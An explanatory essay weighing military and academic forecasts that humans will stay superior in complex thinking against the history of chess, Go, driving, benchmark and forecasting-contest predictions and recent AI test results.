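# Could surprise advances in AI overturn forecasts that humans will stay superior in complex thinking?

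## What do forecasts of lasting human superiority say, and who relies on them?

A forecast of human superiority claims that people will still outperform machines at a stated kind of thinking at a stated date. A common forecast is that machines will take over calculation, search and routine work, while people keep an edge in judgement, strategy and problems that nobody has met before. Armies, firms and schools plan decades ahead, so they have to guess how much mental work will stay with people.

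These forecasts are usually about complex cognition, which combines several mental abilities to work on an ill-defined problem. A problem is ill-defined when nobody can write down in advance what counts as a solution or which moves are open. Chess is hard but well defined, because the rules fix the moves and checkmate settles the result. A general responding to a naval blockade faces an ill-defined problem, because he has to work out what the other side wants, what his own government will accept and what would count as success. Planning, research and diagnosing a patient with conflicting symptoms are other examples.

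In *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024) judged it "highly unlikely" that AI will replace human rationality in forming military strategy during crises by 2040. (DOTMLPF-P is the military's checklist for designing a force, from doctrine and organisation to facilities and policy.) The five officers worked on the study from October 2023 to May 2024, as students at the Army War College. General James Rainey had asked them which functions of command would stay with people between 2030 and 2040, with machines as aids. The study is student work and not official policy, but Rainey headed Army Futures Command, which designs the US Army's future forces.

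### Four claims in one sentence

The forecast sounds plain, but it could mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

It could mean that machines cannot do the task at all. One convincing success refutes that.

A forecast of lasting human superiority could mean that machines will keep doing the task worse than experts do. Testing this requires comparing specific people with specific machines under the same conditions, and the result depends on which people are chosen. In *Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, Dear (2024) points out that testers tend to compare AI with the best human performers, while armed forces also employ many average ones. A machine could therefore beat most of a headquarters staff while experts still outperformed it.

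A third reading is that people working with machines beat machines alone. In chess, this stopped being true. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but Dear writes that by 2024 the computer alone could beat the team. A human partner's corrections help only while they remove more errors than they add.

A forecaster may also mean that people should keep the role however well machines score on tests. Timothy Mallard, an army chaplain who directs ethics teaching at the War College, takes this position in an interview that Frazier and colleagues print as an annex. He argues that machines lack moral agency, so nobody will ever charge one with violating the law of armed conflict, and the blame falls on whoever programmed it or released it into battle. Test results can't refute this position, but they may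 make it harder to maintain. Dear expects leaders to hand over control of vehicles and other systems once courts start to rule against organisations that kept a person in charge where a machine would have been statistically safer.

Forecasters cause problems when they defend one of these claims with evidence for another. If an army keeps its commanders because machines supposedly cannot reason about strategy, a machine that can will look like a reason to remove the commanders, even though the argument from responsibility is unaffected.

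### What the crisis forecast rests on

Colonel Erin Frazier wrote the crisis chapter alone, and its summary mixes a claim about who will make decisions with a claim about what machines can do. She writes that commanders are "highly likely" to remain the sole decision makers on strategy in a crisis because AI will not adequately replicate human rationality and intentionality by 2040. She adds that decisions in a crisis should respect democratic principles, a reason that would hold however capable machines became. In another annex, where Frazier and colleagues cross-check their chapters, the same chapter has a weaker title, in which AI use in strategic decisions is "likely" and human *involvement* is "highly likely". A commander who approves whatever the machine proposes would be involved without being the sole decision maker.

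The chapter argues that AI systems of 2024 handle ethical considerations and cultural nuance badly, while human commanders can reason about ethics. It adds that anticipating an adversary takes psychology, history and a feel for unpredictable behaviour, and that AI brings its own dangers to war, including automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Frazier supports these points with scholarly articles, and she grants AI a growing part in translation, in spotting points where a conflict may escalate and in crisis management generally. She reports no test in which officers and machines tackled the same strategic problem, and no trend over time. Her forecast assumes that AI's current weaknesses will last until 2040, but she gives no separate argument for this.

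Some of the evidence counts against forecasts of lasting human superiority. Automation bias is a human failing. Frazier credits human leaders with avoiding the Einstellung effect (in which a familiar solution blocks a better one) and the illusion of control, but psychologists discovered both biases by studying people.

The team took its wording from Kesselman's list, which assigns each phrase a range of probabilities: "likely" means 56 to 70%, "highly likely" 71 to 85%, and "almost certain" 86 to 99%. If commanders are 71 to 85% likely to remain the sole decision makers, there is a 15 to 29% chance that they will not. "Highly unlikely" here covers odds of up to two in seven, or a risk of about 1 to 2% a year if spread evenly over sixteen years, although in ordinary speech the phrase suggests something a planner may ignore.

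Frazier gives the estimate "high" analytic confidence, which the team defines as a rating of the sources and working method, not of the chance that the estimate is right. She also says that she worked alone, used no structured method and considers the estimate sensitive to new information because of its long time frame.

Colonel Robert Jordan's chapter on human tasks is more cautious. He names three skills as "likely" to be crucial for people in the 2030s. Perspective taking means understanding what a machine can and can't do without imagining a human mind inside it. Performance monitoring means noticing when an autonomous system needs correction. Conflict resolution means dealing with clashes between what people expect of machines and what the machines do. Jordan would keep a person as monitor mainly because people adapt to situations outside a machine's training. He considers the objection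 that AI might one day monitor better, and replies that people supply ethical oversight, cultural understanding and an empathy that AI can only mimic. This reply supports the claim that people should hold the role, but it is weaker support for the claim that they would perform it better, because a good enough imitation of sound judgement would produce the same decisions.

Jordan also says his estimate could change with regulation, simpler ways of working with machines, public adjustment to AI, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something beyond it. AGI means a system that matches people across most mental work. The team therefore acknowledged the possibility of a surprise advance in the last lines of a chapter, but gave no probability for it.

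The evidence that fits the crisis forecast least well is in the same report. In Annex H, Frazier and colleagues compare 2024 language models with people on a range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, using scores from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. For many of these benchmarks, they also estimate how long AI will need to surpass people. The years in the last column below are these estimates added to 2024.

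| Ability | AI score | Human score | Estimated time to surpass people | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 84.3% | 90% | 1–2 years | 2025–2026 |
| Acting as an agent (AgentBench) | 4.01 out of 5 | not given | 2–4 years | 2026–2028 |
| Planning (PlanBench) | 34.3% | not given | 3–5 years | 2027–2029 |
| Moral reasoning (MoCa) | "approaching human performance" | not given | 3–5 years | 2027–2029 |
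| Abstraction from examples (ConceptARC) | 69% | 95% | 3–5 years | 2027–2029 |
| General reasoning (GPQA) | 41% | 72.5% (experts) | 4–6 years | 2028–2030 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 4.8% | not given | 5 years or more | 2029 or later |

Planning and moral reasoning are closely related to the main abilities Frazier says machines will lack in 2040, yet her own team expected AI to outperform people on tests of both before 2030. These forecasts can be reconciled, because PlanBench sets puzzles such as stacking blocks in a given order, which is very different from handling a blockade, and a good score on moral test cases does not make a machine accountable for a war. But Frazier does not make this argument, and the annex gives no method for its estimates. The main text adds to the tension with her forecast, because the team scored people and machines on six criteria of ethical decision-making,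 found people well ahead on flexibility in 2024, and expected machines to gain flexibility by 2040.

### Two other answers

A year earlier, another student team had answered a related question for the same general in *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023). The team placed military systems on four scales, for social interaction, autonomy, breadth of ability and robotics, and asked how far they would move along each. They thought it "highly likely" that by 2040 many systems, including some for command and for intelligence, would show "human-like cognitive ability". Many staff officers would probably no longer sit with the commander, because artificial agents working from dispersed sites would replace or augment them. The team also expected a shift to "human on the loop" autonomy, in which a person supervises and can step in, but the machine does not wait for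 approval. Waiting may take too long in defence against missiles and cyberattacks. The team rated its confidence as moderate and noted that its members were not experts in the subject.

The conclusions of the two reports can both come true, since a human commander could lead an artificial staff, but their reasons are harder to reconcile. If command systems have human-like cognitive ability by 2040, the army could no longer justify keeping a human commander on the ground that AI fails to replicate human rationality, and would need another reason.

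Dear's SCSP paper goes further, looking at 2035 to 2050. He starts from crowd forecasts on the website Metaculus. In September 2024, these predicted a weak form of AGI in 2027, a system better than people at every cognitive task before the end of 2029, and one better at physical tasks too in 2032. If anything like that happens, Dear argues, machines will lead in all decisions, including those about war, because taking authority away from the better strategist will be too risky. People will choose the aims and accept or reject the trade-offs the machine presents, but in tactical fighting they won't have time even for that. He gives a 95% chance that AI will remain the servant in this arrangement, though he expects leaders to rely heavily on its advice even when they set its limits.

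Dear runs an AI start-up and is giving his own views, and his whole argument depends on the "if". His supporting cases are mostly games. StarCraft II and Stratego hide information from the players, which makes them closer to war than chess is, but they still have fixed rules and a clear winner, so they are not ill-defined problems. He also cites an expert survey and gives its midpoint for human-level machine intelligence as 2040, although the words he quotes from it, "down thirteen years from 2060", imply 2047. The paper is most useful for showing what the War College forecast excludes. Frazier and Dear both keep a person at the top, but Frazier has that person form the strategy, while Dear has them approve it.

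### An old way of dividing the work

An early, well-known version of the thinking behind these forecasts appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council. Fitts and his colleagues considered people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, storing information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to rules) and exercising judgement. They considered machines better at working fast, applying force, doing repetitive work, deducing, calculating, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, and handling many operations at once. Engineers later nicknamed the scheme MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

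In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues were advising designers on what to automate with the machines of the day, so they didn't need to predict what later machines could do. Their list becomes a forecast only when someone assumes that the human column will stay the same. Jordan's chapter makes a very similar division, with AI ahead in processing and analysing data and people ahead in interpreting it with ethics, culture and empathy in mind. But people have already lost some of the advantages listed in 1951. Pattern recognition was one of them, and according to the War College team's Annex H, machines passed people at classifying images in 2015.

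Newer planning advice keeps this division of labour. In May 2026, Langan Riekhof and Lin wrote *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. They suggest using AI to generate scenarios and repeatedly run wargames, which leaves human decision makers more time to prepare. They assume that people will keep making the decisions, but they don't claim that people have better judgement or say how long this will last.

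### When a forecast becomes a planning assumption

A forecast does little harm until it becomes a planning assumption, which is a statement about the future that must be true for a plan to work. A planner can identify such an assumption by supposing the statement is false and checking whether the plan would still work.

Langan Riekhof and Lin build on this idea by defining a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly and significantly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response.

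Under the definition, whether an advance is a surprise depends on what the decision maker expected. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model, R1, and shocked policymakers in Washington who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because they had followed the published work. So a breakthrough can surprise an army even when specialists expected it.

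An advance can upset plans just by arriving earlier than expected. US intelligence already knew an atomic bomb was possible, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, at least five years before US intelligence expected it to. Likewise, if machines that match human strategists arrived in 2032, they would upset a plan built on the 2040 forecast, even if everyone had expected them by 2050.

The surprise could also be that AI falls short. If an army relies on the 2023 report and trains fewer staff officers because it expects artificial ones, and those prove unreliable, its planning assumption will also have been false. It will then need a major response, including finding officers to make up the shortage.

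The assumption that people will stay ahead is easy to overlook. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the most deeply embedded assumptions are the hardest to catch because "they don't feel like assumptions". At least four kinds of decision rely on this one.

Staffing plans rely most directly on the forecast that humans will stay superior in complex thinking. Frazier and colleagues think it "almost certain" that by 2040 soldiers will need much less physical and more technical skill, and they expect a shift from physical to cognitive roles. This would move soldiers out of work that machines are taking over and into work where lasting human superiority is disputed. If the forecast is wrong, the army will have moved them into the wrong roles.

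Staffing plans also shape training. The same team recommends intuition drills for ethical decisions, and expects military organisations to select people for adaptability, cultural intelligence and moral acuity by 2035. If machines became the better strategists, lessons meant to help officers outperform them would lose their value, but some of these measures would still be useful because a commander who must answer for a decision needs to understand it.

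Human oversight also depends on the assumption that people will stay superior in complex thinking. A supervisor on the loop is useful only if he can recognise a bad decision. Dear recalls that the program AlphaZero played chess and Go in ways that people had not, and that grandmasters later learned from it. An officer who watches a machine make a similarly unfamiliar move has seconds to decide whether it is brilliant or a mistake, and his legal authority to stop the machine does not help him decide.

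Schools have the longest delay between relying on a forecast and seeing the results. A child who starts at six in the autumn of 2026 will leave secondary school around 2038, close to the War College's horizon, and will then work for another forty years. A defence ministry can cancel a contract when an assumption fails, but a school system has no comparable way to undo twelve years of preparing children for jobs it expected people to keep.

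## How have earlier forecasts about human superiority turned out?

Since the 1950s, people have forecast what machines will and won't be able to do, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. Machines have often won particular games or passed particular tests sooner than forecasters expected. Other forecasts, that machines would take over whole jobs, have been too early by years or decades.

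### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Dreyfus (1965) assessed the prediction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. The chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess" two years before the deadline.

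That line describes the programs of 1965, although it is easy to mistake for a prediction. Dreyfus's actual forecast was broader and had no date. He argued that people rely on abilities that nobody could program into a digital computer. One was fringe consciousness, a background awareness that draws a chess player's attention to the part of the board that matters. Chess seemed to require it because the possible moves and replies multiply too fast for a machine to check them all. He thought significant progress on activities that depend on such abilities would have to wait for a different sort of computer, and the only prototype was the human brain.

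Dreyfus himself lost to a computer in 1967, two years after his paper. His opponent was Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) goes through the moves. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, so the game showed only that programs had reached amateur level. His larger claim failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's date, which was thirty years too early, but he was wrong about what it would take to win. Deep Blue was a digital computer that searched enormous numbers of positions, and it had nothing like fringe consciousness.

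Douglas Hofstadter made a similar mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he speculated that no chess program would be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He gave no date and called his answer a personal opinion. Deep Blue refuted his prediction in 1997.

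In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue but before he lost to it, the computer scientist Davis already considered Hofstadter's speculation disproved. Deep Blue could by then beat almost anyone at chess, but it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?". Davis still defended Hofstadter's underlying idea that a reasoner gains a great deal from being able to step back from a problem and think about it from outside. His evidence was that Kasparov had worked out the machine's weaknesses and exploited them, though this was no longer enough for Kasparov to win the 1997 rematch.

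Some forecasts of human superiority at chess were correct. In 1968 David Levy, an international master (the rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he collected in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. As late as 1984, a panel of experts disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

### Go and driving

After Deep Blue won at chess, people who doubted machines could point to Go, which has far more possible moves. Deep Blue's method of searching ahead seemed hopeless for Go, and strong players relied on a feel for the shape of a position that nobody could put into rules. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it might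 take ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions.

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Hut's forecast was off by about eighty years and Coulom's by eight. Both had good reason to think that faster searching would not be enough. AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned, from human games and from playing against itself, which moves looked promising and which side was winning, so it could search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A machine could learn a substitute for a player's feel for the position, even though no player could explain that feel.

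In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is hard to imagine discovering the rules that would replicate a driver's behaviour. Computers followed rules that programmers had written out, and drivers cannot state the rules they follow. Their argument fit the evidence at the time. In March 2004, the best entrant in a Pentagon race for driverless vehicles covered less than eight miles of a desert course more than 140 miles long.

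How wrong the book's forecast was depends on what counts as driving. In 2010, six years after the book, Google disclosed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with a trained person ready to take over. In October 2020, sixteen years after the book, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

Dreyfus, Hut, and Levy and Murnane all gave sensible reasons why the methods of their day would not work, but they then assumed that no machine could overcome the limits of those methods. Colonel Frazier makes the same assumption in his forecast for 2040.

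### Machines that were due too soon

Simon was no more cautious in 1965 than he had been in his chess prediction. He wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. More than forty years after that 1985 deadline, they still can't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

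Simon had successes to extrapolate from. By 1957 a program he wrote with Newell and Shaw could prove 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Dreyfus saw early success followed by unexpected difficulty, both here and in other fields. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not. US government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that early progress there had misled people because the many problems researchers solved quickly were the easiest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

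Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Neural networks were improving very fast at recognising images, so he considered it obvious that they would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years are nearly over, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Following his advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse, because training one takes over a decade from the start of university.

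Developers of driverless cars have repeatedly missed their predicted dates. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Waymo took eight years to make that possible, and only in one area. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. These predictions were too optimistic, but forecasts about driving have erred in the other direction too, since anyone who called it beyond computers in 2004 was also wrong.

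*2025 in AI predictions* grades a number of recent forecasts, including Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it marks as mostly false. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin, who posts as Aidan McLau, put a 60% chance on an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These problems are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. None of the models solved one that year, although a 60% forecast should fail four times in ten.

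Hinton's defence that he had the direction right is common. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that publishes predictions and grades them a year later, attributes its misses to timing more than direction. Its 2023 forecast that somebody would spend over a billion dollars training a single model missed the one-year deadline but came true later. Such timing errors matter to planners, who have to decide when to stop hiring people.

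### Forecasts with numbers attached

Most of these forecasters gave no probabilities, so it is hard to measure how wrong they were. Since 2021, the organizers of several contests have asked for numerical forecasts.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his group asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI score on each of four benchmarks every June for the next four years. Each question had $5,000 in prizes. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

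| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems, with answers written out freely | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

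In 2021, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH. Forecasters expected the score to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges that forecasters were 90% sure would contain them.

Careless forecasting doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of 2026 MATH scores from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a special interest in AI. The group saw only about a one in four chance that scores would be above 50% by then. Researchers in the field would probably have done worse. When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what machines could do.

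There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the error. First, Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, guessed there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he thought his MATH forecast would have failed anyway. Second, Google published the MATH result, from a model called Minerva with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score on record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

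Forecasters then adjusted their predictions. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported a best MATH score of 69.6% in June 2023, a little below the middle of his own forecast. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated the score, with a final median of 76.3% (*What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*). The Hypermind forecasters again underestimated performance on MMLU, by a wide margin.

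The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger contest in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

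| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians, with new problems every year, so an AI system can't have seen the answers. As Margondai and colleagues recount, DeepMind's systems reached silver standard in 2024, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took days of computing. A year later a Google system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and it worked in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants. All the AI systems that won gold in 2025 failed on the sixth problem,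 usually the hardest. In July 2026 several systems scored a perfect 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

A single event that was given a 2.3% chance proves little when it happens, since about one in 43 such events should. The four outcomes together are harder to excuse. If they were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' estimates about 1 in 500. The true chance was much higher, because the same advances in language models lay behind all four. It may be fairer to say that both groups missed one large development that affected all four outcomes.

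The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts forecast $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On MATH, however, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

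The War College annex includes an estimate, already proved wrong, that AI would not surpass experts before 2028 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Margondai and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024. That is well above the annex's figure for experts.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, taken at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Many of them were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast was very close on two of five benchmarks, one of machine-learning research problems and one of very hard mathematics. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults to repair (88%, against a result of 80.9%), and too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62%, against 82%). The largest miss was on the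 combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion by the end of the year and which was $30.4 billion.

Forecasters can learn to predict benchmark scores a year ahead when they have a recent trend to work from. Military and school plans rely on forecasts for fifteen years ahead or more, and no forecasting contest has run that long.

### ARC-AGI-2

Claims about human advantage can go out of date quickly, as ARC-AGI-2 shows. It is a set of visual puzzles that ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released in March 2025. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, has to work out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. The designers wanted to measure how well a person or machine copes with something new, one of the abilities that forecasts of lasting human superiority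 rely on most.

People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts at the puzzles, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, and nearly every puzzle was solved by at least some people. The leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out.

In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still counted performance on ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages. They cited results from the end of 2025, when, by their account, the best verified commercial systems were far below the human baseline "despite intense effort". But in July 2026 ARC Prize listed a system at 92.5%, so the gap on this test had closed about sixteen months after the test's release.

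The paper discounts results that companies report about themselves and warns that the human advantages it lists have been shrinking "benchmark by benchmark". Despite this care, some of its findings went out of date in the months between gathering the evidence and publishing it, a delay that used to be harmless. Army doctrines and school curricula take much longer to write than research papers, so they are more exposed to this problem.

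A score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 is well above the 62% success rate of individual human attempts, but below what people achieved as a group, since at least one person solved nearly every puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 also does not test strategy or judgement. ARC Prize has since released a harder, interactive successor, and scores on it are also rising.

### What does the record prove?

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". The cases above seem to support this, but they are the ones people remember. Writers have often retold the stories of Dreyfus and Hinton because a confident expert who is proved wrong makes a good story. Hardly anyone retells Levy's bet, because he predicted that nothing dramatic would happen and nothing did. There must have been many other correct forecasts of this kind that few people remember. For example,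 everyone who said in 1965 that machines would not be able to do all human work by 1985 was right.

A collection of famous failures shows that confident forecasts can be badly wrong in either direction, but not how often they are wrong or which error is more common.

Another difficulty is that people change their minds about what a test means after a machine passes it, which critics call moving the goalposts. Hofstadter looks like a clear case. In 1979 he thought that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, yet Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as later saying that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He thought the victory showed nothing about how people play.

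Hofstadter cared about general intelligence and had used chess as a sign of it. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence, so it is reasonable to stop using chess as the test. But he should also become less confident that he can tell which tasks need general intelligence, because he had thought chess was one of them. The same applies to anyone who now decides that ARC-AGI-2 never measured the ability to handle new problems, and names another test that they are sure machines will fail.

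Enthusiasts also change the standard for success, usually by making a small success sound like a large one. In the 1960s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby said that Gelernter's geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that the program had proved an elementary theorem about triangles with two equal sides, and that Pappus had announced the same proof around the year 300.

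Test conditions can also decide who appears to be ahead. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. A reader asked Steinhardt whether this should count, and another replied that it should not, because the people used for comparison had worked without calculators. The War College annex gives the same figure for AI. If the figure comes from the same result, the annex compared an AI that could run code with people who had no calculators.

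Even a fair win on a benchmark doesn't mean a machine can do the job. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that intelligence testing developed around written answers to set questions, and that this preference has shaped how people pursue and judge AI. Jobs rarely consist of answering such questions. In one study that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the cases were chosen for being extremely difficult, the physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search the literature or ask colleagues, which they would do at work. The study also came from the system's developer.

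Conversely, plenty of people do research in mathematics but could not win Olympiad gold, the standard that machines reached in 2025. A mathematician who commented on Steinhardt's first report said that he knew of at least one such assistant professor.

This helps explain why forecasters have erred in both directions. Some predicted that a machine would not pass a test, but the test was often a narrow task that engineers could work on directly and measure. Others predicted that a machine would take over a job, often by extrapolating from success at one part of it, as Hinton did from reading images. This pattern fits most of the cases here, but most of them are famous and may not be typical.

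### How to draw a fair sample

To find out how reliable such forecasts are, a researcher would have to choose them without knowing how they turned out. She might take every forecast comparing people with machines from a fixed list of journals, newspapers and official reports published between, say, 1960 and 2010. She would keep only those with a date and a checkable result, and record how many she dropped. People who did not know the outcomes would write the rules for judging each forecast. She would then score all the forecasts she kept, including the dull ones, and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule such as extending the trend.

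No study discussed here has checked earlier forecasts about complex cognition against what happened. Levy (1997), who had won a bet about computer chess, reviewed two decades of predictions about the game and compared them with projections based on search speed and the yearly gain in playing strength. His review covers only one game, and he made the comparison after Deep Blue had won.

The closest thing to a fair sample is a set of 111 questions about AI progress that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The questions were written before the outcomes were known, so nobody could select only the forecasts that had failed. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and checked where each result fell within the crowd's predicted range. If the crowd's forecasts were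 not biased too high or too low, the results should be spread evenly through those ranges.

Prieto found no evidence that the crowd's forecasts tended to be too high or too low across all 69 questions. Within subjects, however, the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies, though this could have been chance. Prieto doubts that all of the questions are informative about AI. One, for example, concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions were also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the 2025 survey, the economic error was reversed, with revenue far above the forecast.

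Researchers build benchmarks that current machines do badly on, because a test that machines already pass isn't useful. A forecaster who predicts a score of 12.7% can be too high by at most 12.7 points, but too low by as many as 87. Large forecasting errors on a new benchmark will therefore tend to be underestimates, even if forecasters don't generally underestimate AI.

The questions resolved so far also mostly had short deadlines, and they concern things that are easy to count. None of the contests described here has scored a forecast about whether a machine can form a better crisis strategy than an experienced commander.

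## What is a nonlinear advance, and has AI had any?

A nonlinear advance is progress that a straight-line projection from the recent past would miss. People often call rapid progress nonlinear, such as the sevenfold rise in MATH scores within a year. Nonlinear advances can happen in at least four ways, and a careful forecaster could have predicted some of them.

The most ordinary kind of nonlinear advance is steady exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. If something grows from 1 to 10 in one year, a straight-line forecast puts it at 19 the next year, but another year of tenfold growth would take it to 100. AI's raw inputs may be growing that fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in computing hardware grows about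 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get the same result with a third of the computing. These factors multiply to about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. Such growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Anyone who plots it that way can extend the line, so until the growth runs into a limit, it surprises only people who use an ordinary scale.

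A threshold effect is a sudden change in success at a whole task, caused by gradual improvement in its parts. Aeroplanes flew faster and further from 1903 onwards, but they could not make crossing the Atlantic any faster until they could cover about 1,600 miles of open ocean. In 1919 a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a review of work by the research group AI Impacts, sixteen years of steady gains in aircraft thus produced a sudden jump in the record for crossing the ocean. A forecaster who had followed the range of aircraft as well as that record could have predicted roughly when the jump would happen.

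A discontinuity is a jump above the previous trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. Grace estimates that the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Nothing in the history of explosives suggested such a jump. Physicists who understood nuclear fission could see the possibility, but they had discovered fission only a few years earlier.

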